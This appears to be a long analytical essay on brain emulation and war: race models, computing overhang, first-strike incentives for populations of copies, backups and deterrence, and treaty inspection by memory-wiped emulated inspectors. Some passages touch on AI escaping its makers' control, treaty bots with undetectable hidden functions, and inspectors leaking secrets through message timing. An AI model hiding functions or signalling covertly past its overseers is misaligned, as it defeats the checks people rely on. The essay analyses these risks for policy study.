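Good thinking can also shorten the physical work. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992 and relies partly on computer models, though those models draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. A thousand copies of a brilliant designer might find a weapon that needs no new plant, or a way to adapt a weapon already in service. The fixed six years in the example are therefore too long for some weapons, but may be too short for a weapon based on unexplored physics, because there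 would be no earlier data to model it with.

Software is the clearest exception, because finding flaws in an enemy's networks, breaking ciphers and planning campaigns take computers and thought but hardly any materials. In 2026, for example, AI models found cryptographic weaknesses without needing a factory. If a decisive weapon could be software alone, a lead of a few months might be enough. But AI would probably do that work before emulation exists, and the victim might still have submarine missiles that no hacker could reach.

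Emulated researchers would be more useful where they remember something that nobody wrote down. When the United States refurbished one of its submarine warheads in the 2000s, it could no longer make a classified material called Fogbank, because most of the people who knew how had retired and few records survived. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the work. Emulations of the retired staff could have described the old process in detail, but they would not have known why the new version failed. Engineers later found that the old process had worked because of an impurity whose importance the original staff had not understood.

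A short lead in emulation would therefore rarely become a decisive lead in heavy weapons. In the missile example, a state one year ahead of its rival would finish its missile one year earlier, but it would then have to build enough missiles to matter, and the rival would spend that year building too.

### Computing overhang

How many copies a state could run when emulation first works depends on which obstacle is overcome last. Sandberg explains why in a post summarising a talk on AI that he gave with Shulman.

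If computing is the last technology to mature, the scans and the neuroscience will be ready before any machine is powerful enough to run a mind. The first emulation will then use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. They can add copies only as they get more chips, so the population grows no faster than the hardware. If the stock of chips grows by 30% a year, one emulation becomes about 14 after ten years, which gives other countries time to notice and respond.

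If the neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept improving while researchers were stuck. This leaves spare computing capacity, called a computing overhang, which copies of an emulation can fill as soon as someone solves the final problem. The same thing happens if scanning comes last, except that the first copies may all come from one or two people. Sandberg warned that such a sudden breakthrough would give the first mover a strong advantage and a reason to compromise on safety. It would also be hard to prepare for, because years of disappointing results would have convinced most governments that no breakthrough was near.

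By the central estimate, the overhang already exists. If someone solved the neuroscience tomorrow, the world's chips could run about 2,000 copies. Miller imagined a group spending $300 million to rent enough off-peak computing for a thousand hours to prove that it had made an emulation. At $40,000 an hour, that would now cost $40 million. Missing knowledge of how neurons behave and learn is a much bigger obstacle than a lack of chips. This is more dangerous than the reverse, because many copies could run as soon as someone solved the neuroscience.

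The overhang is less alarming than it sounds because the chips are already in use for AI, and a government could not requisition them without its rivals and its own businesses noticing.

### Hurry or wait?

Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because the overhang grows with every year of delay and slower computers would make the effects of emulation more gradual. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Scans of many people would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to fill every post.

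If the chip stock grows by 30% a year, bringing emulation forward from 2046 to 2041 would reduce the number of copies the world could initially run from about 380,000 to about 100,000. Even 100,000 would hardly be a gradual start, and nobody knows how much it would cost to gain those five years. Eckersley and Sandberg published their argument in 2014, when it was easier to imagine that computers would only just be able to run the first emulations.

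Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate the order of events. The model runs the same calculation many times, each time drawing random values from plausible ranges for the computing an emulation needs, the money available, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. In one set of results, emulation had an even chance of arriving by 2059 if it arrives at all, with a quarter of the runs before 2047 and a quarter after 2074. It had a 10% chance of arriving by 2040.

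The cause of the delay matters more here than the dates. In Sandberg's model, different technologies came last in different runs, and in some runs computing power had by then vastly exceeded what an emulation needs. Emulation tended to arrive early when a fairly simple model of the brain was enough, while late arrivals were more likely to have been delayed by computing. The model's ranges were informed guesses, and Sandberg assumed that the price of computing would level off around 2040. If the price keeps falling after that, late arrivals will have a larger computing overhang than the model suggests.

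In 2026 a critic of emulation research argued online that nobody should hurry, because the work would produce dangerous AI on the way. Before laboratories can emulate a whole mind, they will have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of a patch of cortex or of how a neuron learns. AI companies could enlarge these, train them on other tasks and combine them with their own systems. The result might have the brain's ability to learn without the motives that lead most people to treat others decently. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would increase this risk, since it is easier to train a model to be useful than to make it work as a human brain does. On this view, the research would do harm until it was almost finished, and only complete success would make it beneficial.

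One participant replied that a wiring map alone would reveal little, because it does not show how the cortex learns and thousands of published studies already describe the cortex. The participant added that a map might make AI safer by helping researchers find the circuits behind compassion and other human drives. The critic was less hopeful about this safety benefit but agreed that mapping was among the less dangerous kinds of work.

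Another participant proposed starting with flies and mice and checking each emulation against the living animal, since an emulated mouse poses no risk of takeover. The critic answered that someone else could take the emulated mouse cortex, multiply it and train it. The participant said that AI companies were advancing quickly anyway, so a leak would hardly matter. The critic replied that a human emulation is worth the effort only if brains can do something important that AI cannot, and that AI companies would be the first to gain this ability.

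That last reply is a good one, but it also limits the critic's argument. If AI can soon do everything brains can do, partial emulations will add little. The danger is greatest if AI stalls, or if governments halt its development while brain research continues. A laboratory could then undermine the halt without intending to build AI. In 2010 Sandberg thought that emulation research might well trigger AI, and that this would be a relatively good outcome because AI would come early, while hardware was scarce. That reason no longer applies, because 40 million chips are already installed.

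Neither side makes a strong case for a crash programme. Moving quickly now offers only a modest benefit, and the harm from partial emulations is speculative. Mapping the brains of flies and mice looks reasonable on either side's account, since it teaches scientists a lot and does not bring anyone close to emulating a general.

### A model of the race

Fear of losing could lead states to cut corners even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the size of this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed the model for AI but say it also fits other technologies that give the first to succeed a large advantage.

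In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

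Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by taking risks when *μ* is small. In the Nash equilibrium, each team chooses its best level of safety given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

The table applies the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived to a few cases.

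| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a greater role for skill. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. This is because weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

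Surprisingly, more knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2 over the second team, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to take risks. But when enmity is moderate and skill matters less, as in the fourth row, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

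The model applies to emulation only if winning matters a great deal and cutting precautions saves time. Hanson disputes the first condition, and the time needed to build weapons makes it less likely to hold. Developers might save time by skipping careful consent from volunteers, strong computer security or limits on what copies may control. But skipping tests of whether the emulation is sane could cause delays, since a confused copy is no use as a weapons designer.

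Finally, the model assumes that a failure would be a disaster for everyone. An unsafe AI might escape its makers' control and do worldwide harm, and so might an AI built from a partial emulation. A human emulation that went mad while running on 20,000 chips would be a disaster mainly for itself, and technicians could switch it off. The model fits better if a government has already given thousands of copies control of its weapons. It also assumes that each team chooses only once and cannot bargain, whereas real states can watch one another for years and make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues themselves recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

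### What governments pay for now

Several governments fund large brain projects, but their stated goals do not suggest a race to emulate. In *Neurotechnology and international security*, Margaret Kosal and Joy Putney compared the American BRAIN Initiative with the China Brain Project to predict which country would first adopt brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a machine. The American project aims to show how individual cells and circuits interact, while the Chinese one aims to diagnose and treat brain disorders, imitate human intelligence and connect people with machines. Both projects have possible military uses, but emulating a particular person is not a stated aim of either.

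Kosal and Putney expect China to adopt the interfaces first, although it started later and with less money. They considered advantages including its form of government, the goals of its armed forces, social attitudes and its supply of research monkeys. They think the first country to adopt the interfaces could shape international rules on their use in war, and that citizens of countries that adopt later might have to trust foreign companies with data from their brains. This first-mover advantage is much milder than the one Shulman describes. Kosal and Putney also note that followers sometimes gain by learning from the leader's mistakes.

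The clearest link between brain mapping and national security is MICrONS, the mouse-cortex mapping project. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US spy agencies, launched it hoping to use the brain's methods to improve machine learning. This is closer to the 2026 critic's fear than to Shulman's, because the agency wanted better AI, not copies of people. So far there is little evidence for the critic's fear, since the advances behind current AI models came from other work.

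China's best-known result is a human-sized brain simulation by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. A laboratory could make the simulation much bigger without getting closer to emulating a person. Either country could have a secret programme that its published aims don't mention, but it would face the same gaps in neuroscience.

Public budgets are also far too small for a race. The BRAIN Initiative received about $400 million in 2024, down from $680 million the year before. If the first human emulation cost $20 billion, towards the low end of Max Schons's estimate of tens of billions, paying for it would take the initiative's entire budget for fifty years at the 2024 level. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and the United States spent nearly all of it in about three years.

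Low spending today is weak evidence of what governments would do after a convincing demonstration. Miller expected the race to begin once someone had made a single slow and expensive emulation, because everyone could then foresee cheap ones. Governments could also easily afford the earlier steps. Asimov Press describes a route to a complete map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft. A defence ministry could pay for that without its rivals seeing any change in its budget.

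## Would states with uploaded populations be more likely to go to war?

Even if every state had emulation, they would still face one another's nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on leaders and citizens fearing destruction, and people who have backups or don't mind deletion may fear it less. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever struck first would completely destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants cared about their own lives, each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism, whose members already accept deletion, could treat the loss as routine, because it would soon build new hardware "using the spoils of war" and run as many copies as before.

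### When a first strike would pay

The choice can be written as an inequality. Let peace be worth 1 to whoever decides. *W* is the worth of life after victory, *s* is the chance of surviving to enjoy it, and *q* is the chance that the enemy will strike first if the decider waits, which would leave nothing. Striking is the better choice if

*s* × *W* > 1 − *q*.

If her state strikes, a citizen who values her own survival has a 10% chance of living through the retaliation. Even if victory made her life twice as good, striking would be worth only 0.2 times as much as peace, so she should prefer peace unless an enemy attack is more than 80% likely. A superorganism values the survival of its lineage, and the chance of that is practically 100% in Shulman's case. If victory doubles its territory and resources, striking is worth twice as much as peace, so the superorganism should attack even an enemy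 that poses no threat.

The table applies the inequality to other cases, using made-up values and assuming that the enemy would not attack.

| Who decides, and what is at risk | Chance of survival (*s*) | Worth of victory (*W*) | Worth of striking | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens without backups | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| Superorganism that can lose only running copies | 100% | 2 | 2 | Yes |
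| Superorganism that may lose its power stations and chip factories for good | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| Superorganism whose enemy also has safe backups | 80% | 1.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Citizens with safe backups who count restoration as survival | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Government that gives 60% of the weight to biological citizens and 40% to a superorganism | 10% and 100% | 2 | 0.9 | No |

The fifth case shows that a population can be dangerous without being a superorganism. Ordinary selfish people might also support a first strike if they trusted their backups and expected to wake up a few months later on the winning side.

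Fear of being attacked also makes striking first more attractive. In the third case, the superorganism would attack if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 20%. If the enemy knew this, it would have more reason to attack first.

Citizens rarely make such decisions, however, and a leader can be indifferent to casualties without ruling a superorganism. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. China never started a nuclear war, even after it had the bomb. In a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that coordination in war requires shared values. The history of conscription supports his view, since states have sent millions of conscripts to their deaths without making them indifferent to dying. A superorganism would mainly remove the resistance that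 a reckless leader might otherwise meet.

### What retaliation would destroy

Shulman's argument depends on a quick recovery. Emulations run on computers, so an attack that killed 90% of them would probably destroy about 90% of the computers too. The survivors would need factories to replace those machines and power stations to run them. They could expect few spoils, because a completely destroyed enemy would have no working factories to capture.

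Chip production is especially easy to cripple. A handful of plants, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A state that wanted to deter a superorganism would therefore threaten its chip plants, power stations and stored minds. The superorganism should fear losing any prospect of running its copies again, even if it might not fear losing 90% of them.

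A third power would also make the strike much less attractive. Shulman's attacker can rebuild in peace only because no other state is left to threaten it. Suppose three equal states grow at the same rate, and one destroys another but loses 90% of its own economy. By the time the attacker regains its old size, the third state will have grown by the same factor and will still be ten times as large.

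### Backups and deterrence

Backups could also make war less likely. If a state keeps copies of its people at many secret sites, an enemy cannot count on destroying it in one attack. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance that at least one survives is 65%, and with 44 sites it is 99%. Leaders who trusted these backups could wait to find out whether a radar warning was real before ordering retaliation. This might be backups' most valuable contribution to peace, since false alarms are among the most likely ways for a nuclear war to start.

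A backup cannot retaliate while it is only a file. Retaliation requires weapons that survive the attack and someone able to order their use. An emulated commander would need a bunker with about 20,000 chips and 13 megawatts of power, far more than a living deputy would need. Missile submarines already make a disarming strike very hard. Backups would therefore do more to protect a population than to strengthen its threat to retaliate.

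Protecting a population can upset deterrence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that could shield its cities might feel free to strike first. Backups of uploaded people would have a similar effect if only one side had them. That side would have less to fear from retaliation, and its rival might be tempted to attack before the backups were complete. If both sides had backups, neither would gain much from a strike, because the other would restore its people.

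A superorganism would need far less storage to back itself up than a population of different people would. A million copies of one person need only one saved state at each site, which fits on about 120 large hard drives, while a million different people would need about 120 million drives for each complete set of backups. The superorganism would therefore be the easiest population to restore, as well as the least afraid of losing individual members.

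### How fast could the winner recover?

An economy cut to 10% of its size has to double about 3.3 times to recover (2^3.3 ≈ 10), so its doubling time determines how long recovery takes. The doubling time also determines how large an advantage a state gets from starting to grow six months before an equal rival.

| Economy doubles every | Time to recover from 10% | Advantage from a six-month lead |
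|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 8,192 times as large |
| Month | 3.3 months | 64 times as large |
| Year | 3.3 years | 41% larger |
| 15 years | 50 years | 2.3% larger |
| 20 years | 66 years | 1.7% larger |

These recovery times assume that the surviving tenth of the economy includes a tenth of everything it needs. If the only chip plant is gone, recovery must wait until someone builds another. But recovery can be faster than ordinary growth, because the survivors already know how to make what they lost. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about a decade of 1945, though they had American help and most of their skilled workers were still alive.

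The idea that economic output could double every month, which makes Shulman's case much more plausible, comes mainly from Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is heading towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each change made growth between about 150 and 240 times faster. Another such change would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

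That narrow range makes the forecast look more certain than it is. The forecast rests on only three past accelerations, one of which comes from comparing human economic growth with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Hanson also fitted a second model, which adds four growth curves together. It matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against the first model's 1.7%, but its forecasts for the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years.

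Hanson gave a simpler version in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He noted that farming had made growth about 250 times faster and industry about 60 times faster. The world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years, and he expected a similar change to reduce this to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months. His shorter range roughly fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model, a rate the economy has not reached.

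He also explained how emulation could cause the change. Factories can make machines much faster than parents can raise workers, so a shortage of people limits growth. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog, estimates that factories can double their equipment in a few weeks to a few months. If they could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, output would grow in proportion to the stock of machines. Economists call this an AK model, in which output equals a constant *A* multiplied by capital *K*. If the economy reinvests a share *i* of its output and a share *d* of its capital wears out, capital grows at the rate *iA* − *d*. To double every month, the economy would have to add as many power stations, mines, factories and workers each month as it already had.

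This explanation assumes that emulated workers would be cheap. IEEE Spectrum estimates that the first emulation would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy perhaps millions, and the millionth a few thousand or less. At present prices, even an emulation running at five times human speed would cost 40 times as much to run as its work was worth. Running costs would have to fall at least 40-fold before an emulated population could fund its own growth. That might happen by the 2040s, but djbinder expects purpose-built AI to remain cheaper, so any explosion in growth would probably come from AI and robots.

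Estimated rates for that kind of growth are slower than Hanson's. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses official US figures on what each industry buys from every other and concludes that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double about once a year. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with present physical technology, self-replicating robots would take a similar time to double in number. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. At one doubling a year, the winner of Shulman's war would be weak for more than three years, which is long enough for other states to take advantage.

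### Whole populations in a few buildings

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, which discusses *The Age of Em*, warns that emulations living in a few giant cities would be "extremely vulnerable in war", since a few big bombs could kill them all. IEEE Spectrum describes many billions of emulations, in robot bodies a few millimetres tall, living in the space of one skyscraper. A billion emulations using 13 megawatts each would need nearly 4,000 times as much electricity as the world now generates, so such cities are a very long way off.

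Present hardware would still concentrate many people in one place. A data centre campus using one gigawatt could run about 75 emulations. The 2,000 emulations that the world's chips could support would fit on 27 such campuses, and a state's 500 copies on seven. An enemy could destroy seven known sites without nuclear weapons.

The chips running one mind have to be close together because they exchange results thousands of times a second, but different minds can run further apart. Hanson expects emulations to gather in cities partly because he imagines them running about a thousand times faster than people. Light takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through a cable and back, which would feel like ten seconds to such a mind. At five times human speed, the same delay would feel like a twentieth of a second, so a state could spread its emulated citizens across the country without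 making conversation awkward. Spreading them out would cost more in power lines, cooling and guards, and governments often put off such spending until after an attack.

An enemy could also cut the electricity. If the citizens' saved states survived, they would be stopped rather than killed, and could restart once the power returned, though replacing a large transformer often takes more than a year. Such an attack might tempt a government that would never order a massacre, because it could tell its public that nobody had died. The victims might see it differently, especially if their biological relatives grew old while they waited or if the attacker threatened to erase the files.

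### Crises that move faster than leaders can think

Emulated advisers could help in a crisis that moves only as fast as ships, troops or missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy first leaned towards an air strike and settled on a blockade several days later. The Soviet ships would have moved no faster if he had had emulated advisers, but advisers running at five times human speed could have had 65 days of thought during the 13-day crisis.

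The danger is greater when the moves are digital, such as disabling a power grid or taking over the other side's computers. If emulations on both sides could act without waiting for living leaders, a sequence of moves that took 13 days in 1962 might take less than three days. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, it would take 19 minutes, about as long as a cabinet might take to assemble. IEEE Spectrum predicts that fast minds in key positions would leave slow human committees with little influence. A government could refuse to give emulations such authority, but it would then worry that a rival had granted it.

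Even before emulation exists, AI will probably create pressure on governments to let the fastest system decide, and it will think faster than emulations. Using emulated commanders in place of AI might slow decisions down, but governments would still be under pressure to choose AI because it is faster.

### Would conquest pay?

In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson thought war would stay rare because companies and nations would adopt emulation for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology. James Miller answered that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable, and pointed to the Yanomamö of Brazil, among whom he said more than a third of men die in warfare. He imagined ten people on an island with a fixed supply of food, each of whom could live longest by killing the other nine. Shulman replied that he would not be surprised if a secure ruling elite kept all future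 resources for itself. Miller also suggested that attack might become much easier than defence, giving selfish people another reason to kill everyone else. Shulman thought such an advantage for attackers would only lead states to disarm their rivals and keep them from developing the same technology.

Shulman also argued that emulation would remove one selfish reason for restraint, which is that rulers usually gain more by taxing or trading with people than by killing them. If a person's work is worth less than the food or hardware needed to keep that person alive, only moral reasons remain. Hanson accepted that war could sometimes be profitable but saw no good reason to think it would be in this case.

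Emulation would probably make conquest more profitable. An occupier of a modern country needs millions of skilled people to keep working, and they can strike, flee or sabotage the machines. An occupier that captured a working data centre could load its own loyal emulated workers and would not need the previous ones. But bombing would destroy the hardware, and the defenders could wreck their chips before they surrendered. A state that wanted the hardware would do better to seize it by hacking or with a small raid, so the incentive is stronger for theft than for nuclear war.

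### Counting a rival's strength

Governments have long judged one another partly by population, which changes slowly and is hard to hide. The size of an emulated population is limited by the supply of chips and electricity and by how many chips each mind needs. A small, rich country with cheap electricity could run more emulated people than a poor country of 200 million could afford. If the rich country rented the chips abroad, though, the host government could switch off part of that country's population.

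The number of chips a state needs to run each mind would be the hardest thing for a rival to discover. Suppose one state has 10 million chips and its neighbour has 2 million. If each copy needs 20,000 chips, the first state can run 500 copies and the neighbour 100. If the neighbour's engineers secretly find a way to run a mind on 2,000 chips, the neighbour can run 1,000 copies, more than the first state, without any visible change. States are more likely to fight when each expects to win, and secrets of this kind could lead both sides to believe they were ahead.

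Uploaded populations would also worsen the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms itself. A government might buy a million chips so that 50 dying citizens could live on as emulations. Its neighbour would worry that the same chips could run 50 weapons designers instead. The government could make the switch as soon as it had loaded the files, much faster than it could train an army. Backup vaults would be ambiguous too, because a state would want them whether it feared an attack or planned one.

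At present prices, AI would cause most of this suspicion. The same million chips could run tens of thousands of copies of a frontier AI model, so a worried neighbouring state would have little reason to ask whether the chips were meant for emulations.

### Emulated and biological citizens

Emulations and biological people could also come into conflict within one country. IEEE Spectrum argues that few differences between people lead to war. Tall and short people, for example, trade, make friends and marry, while wars usually break out between separate nations or ethnic groups. On this view, emulations who shared workplaces and families with biological people would be unlikely to attack them.

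Shulman was less reassured. In the exchange on *Emulations Go Foom*, he said that most genocides of the past century had involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. Biological people might become such a minority if they owned most of the capital while poor emulations did most of the work. Even peaceful redistribution could kill them, because an equal share among a vast number of emulations might be too little to feed a human body. Scientific American argues that Hanson is too optimistic in expecting biological people to live on their investments, since smarter emulations should find ways to take that income.

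These fears assume that emulations would be numerous and poor. The world's present chips could run only about 2,000, and each would either be very rich or depend on a rich sponsor. Biological people would be more likely to resent them than the other way round. If a hospital lost electricity so that a few emulated billionaires could keep running, a crowd might well attack the data centre. Even so few emulations could be dangerous if they controlled the army's computers.

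Cheaper copies would cause a problem for democracies. Shulman pointed out that a democracy would have to either deny copies the vote or hand them political power. If each copy had a vote, a party could win an election by buying enough hardware to run more copies. Denying copies the vote could leave a country governing millions of taxpayers who could not vote, which has been a common cause of revolt.

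A domestic dispute could spread abroad if a state claimed the right to protect copies of its citizens in a neighbouring country, much as Germany used German speakers in Czechoslovakia as a pretext in 1938. But copies of the same person on both sides of a border might make war less likely if they trusted each other enough to report their governments' real intentions. After several years in different countries, however, each might see the other as a traitor.

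### When one state permits copying and its rival forbids it

Shulman feared that competition between states would undermine any national ban on mass copying. In the debate that included *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described a similar pattern in earlier economic transitions. Hunters found farming repugnant and farmers felt the same about industry, but the few groups that adopted each new way of life grew so much that they converted or displaced the rest. He also doubted that a ban would hold within a country, since cheap emulated labour would create a large black market.

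Shulman answered that the past is an imperfect guide because the world now has fewer independent states. Whoever led in emulation might be able to end the competition by taking control before others caught up, which earlier leaders could not have done.

The speed of growth determines how much danger a ban would create. Suppose two states start out equal in size and differ only in their laws. The permissive one doubles every month, while the restrictive one hardly grows. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its size, the restrictive state's chance falls from 50% to 33% after one month, 11% after three and 1.5% after six. It would have to change its law, submit or attack within weeks. The permissive state could promise never to use its advantage, but nothing would enforce that promise once it was 64 times as large. A preventive war could then follow. States have attacked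 to prevent smaller shifts in power, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

If the permissive state's economy doubled once a year, its rival's chance of winning would still be 41% after six months and 33% after a year. That would leave some time to negotiate, form alliances or build more weapons. Nuclear weapons would help the rival in either case, because a state with an economy 64 times as large could still lose its cities to a few submarines until it could stop their missiles. Leaders might also get some warning. IEEE Spectrum suggests that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, annual doubling would begin within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

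At present costs, banning mass copying would barely hurt a country. A state that allowed copying would spend about $350 million a year on each copy, for work its rival could get from AI for far less. A state that banned it would give up a few rare specialists and some loyal guards. Banning advanced AI would hurt a country much more, so governments will probably face Shulman's dilemma over AI first.

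Even if copying had no economic value, a restrictive state might still go to war over how its rival treated the copies. In the nineteenth century Britain used its navy against the slave trade, stopping other countries' ships and sometimes attacking ports. A government that regarded deleting a copy as murder might feel a similar duty to stop a neighbour that did it routinely. But if the government bombed the neighbour's data centres, it would kill the people it meant to save, unless it had first got copies of them out.

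## What inspections, treaties and laws could limit these uses?

A treaty against copied soldiers, or against weapons that copied scientists might design, would be of little use unless each side could check that the other was complying. Checking usually means showing secrets to foreigners. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them, partly because visits might expose military and commercial secrets. To avoid this problem, Shulman proposed using inspectors who would see everything and then forget it.

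### Inspectors who forget

Shulman imagined two distrustful states, each governed by copies of one person. But the scheme needs only one trusted emulation on each side, so governments of living people could use it too. Suppose that Norland and Sudland, two invented rivals, have agreed not to make biological weapons, and Norland suspects one of Sudland's vaccine laboratories. An inspection might go like this:

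1. Each state chooses an emulated inspector whose loyalty it has tested, and saves the inspector's state before the visit.
2. Technicians from both states start the two inspectors together, inside a program whose code anyone may read. The program is meant to stop either state from tampering with them.
3. The laboratory opens its camera feeds, notebooks, orders and freezer records to the team. Both inspectors see the same feeds, so Sudland cannot show them different things.
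4. The inspectors question the staff and ask for tests on samples.
5. Each inspector sends one short public message, either "no violation" or "violation". Each has a separate channel, so neither can silence the other.
6. Technicians reset both inspectors to their saved states.

Norland learns whether Sudland is cheating, but not how Sudland makes its vaccines or guards its buildings. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using the same method to search private computers, as Hanson would with his police copies.

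At the central hardware estimate, two emulated inspectors would need 40,000 chips, and running them for 100 hours would cost $8 million. An AI inspector would cost far less and could be reset just as easily. Bostrom and Shulman call AIs that enforce agreements "treaty bots", but they warn that one side might build in a function that the other could not detect. They suggest that the less skilled state design the bot and the more skilled one check it, which works only if the less skilled state can build a good enough bot. Emulations avoid part of this problem because each state sends its own inspector and does not have to trust the other's.

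### Ways to cheat

Anyone can read the program's code, but that doesn't show what the chips running it are doing. If the chips are in Norland, Sudland has to send its secrets abroad by cable. If they are in Sudland, its engineers could tap the memory, feed the inspectors false video, or restart the inspectors after a bad result and repeat the inspection.

Arms controllers faced this problem in the 1990s, when American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments that would measure a nuclear warhead behind a screen and show inspectors only a red or green light. The owner had to be sure that the instrument leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged it. One remedy is to let the inspectors take home a random sample of the equipment and dismantle it. If Sudland had rigged 1% of the chips and Norland dismantled 300, Norland would have a 95% chance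 of finding at least one rigged chip. If Sudland had rigged only 20 of 40,000 chips, the same sample would give Norland about a 14% chance. Twenty chips might be enough to spy on the inspectors, though probably not to control their conclusions.

Tampering would be harder to detect once the inspectors were running, but Sudland might not need to tamper with them. If it had already stolen a copy of Norland's inspector, it could rehearse the visit with the copy many times, then tell the real inspector whichever false story had worked. Norland could protect itself by keeping several inspectors and choosing one at random just before the visit.

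Hidden sites are a bigger weakness. Suppose Sudland declares 100 laboratories, one of which makes weapons, and Norland may inspect 20 each year, chosen at random. Norland has a 20% chance of inspecting the weapons laboratory in the first year and a 67% chance over five years. If Sudland leaves that laboratory off the list, the chance is zero. United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq for about four years after the 1991 Gulf War before its government admitted that it had made biological weapons. Shulman's teams would avoid the problem of hidden sites by observing and testing every citizen, which is far more intrusive than visiting laboratories.

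Resetting the inspectors after each visit also makes hidden sites harder to find. Inspectors often discover these sites by connecting small clues, such as a fermenter that one company sold and no laboratory admits buying. A team that forgets each visit cannot do this. Norland and Sudland could instead wait to reset the team until it had seen every site, but its memories would be extremely valuable intelligence until then.

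Shulman wanted inspectors' messages to be short so that they could not contain codes. A choice between two messages carries only one bit of information, but an inspector who can send the message at any second within an hour can convey nearly 12 more bits through its timing. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one square kilometre in a country 1,000 kilometres across, so two well-timed reports could reveal a secret missile base. Releasing all reports at noon would stop this leak.

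The inspector's one-word report could still reveal a secret. Norland might tell its inspector in advance to report a violation if Sudland had too little vaccine to survive an epidemic. That one bit might be all that a state planning an attack needed. Sudland could protest that the report was false, but other governments could not judge, because the witnesses would have forgotten what they saw. The treaty would need to require a second team, copied from different people, to repeat the inspection before anyone acted on an accusation.

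The scheme looks most useful for a few declared sites and between states with similar technical skill. It could not replace satellites, defectors and ordinary spying, which governments usually rely on to learn where to look.

### From inspection to a singleton

Shulman thought that states could link such schemes until they formed a singleton, or single world authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and borders. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom also describes a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders eventually join out of self-interest. An inspection treaty could grow in the same way if its members traded only with states that admitted the inspectors.

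Inspection alone would not be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002. The scheme would become a singleton only if the joint teams, or forces under their command, could overpower any member that refused to comply.

The case for a singleton is that some dangers come from competition itself. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could also stop states from altering emulations' minds in ways that make them work harder but risk insanity or a change of values. Shulman feared that no state could safely hold back from such experiments while its rivals went ahead. Bostrom and Shulman add that history might speed up as minds do. A country that fought a war every 50 years would fight one every ten if everything in it happened five times as fast.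 Anyone hoping to live a normal lifespan would then need a much more stable peace than any in the past.

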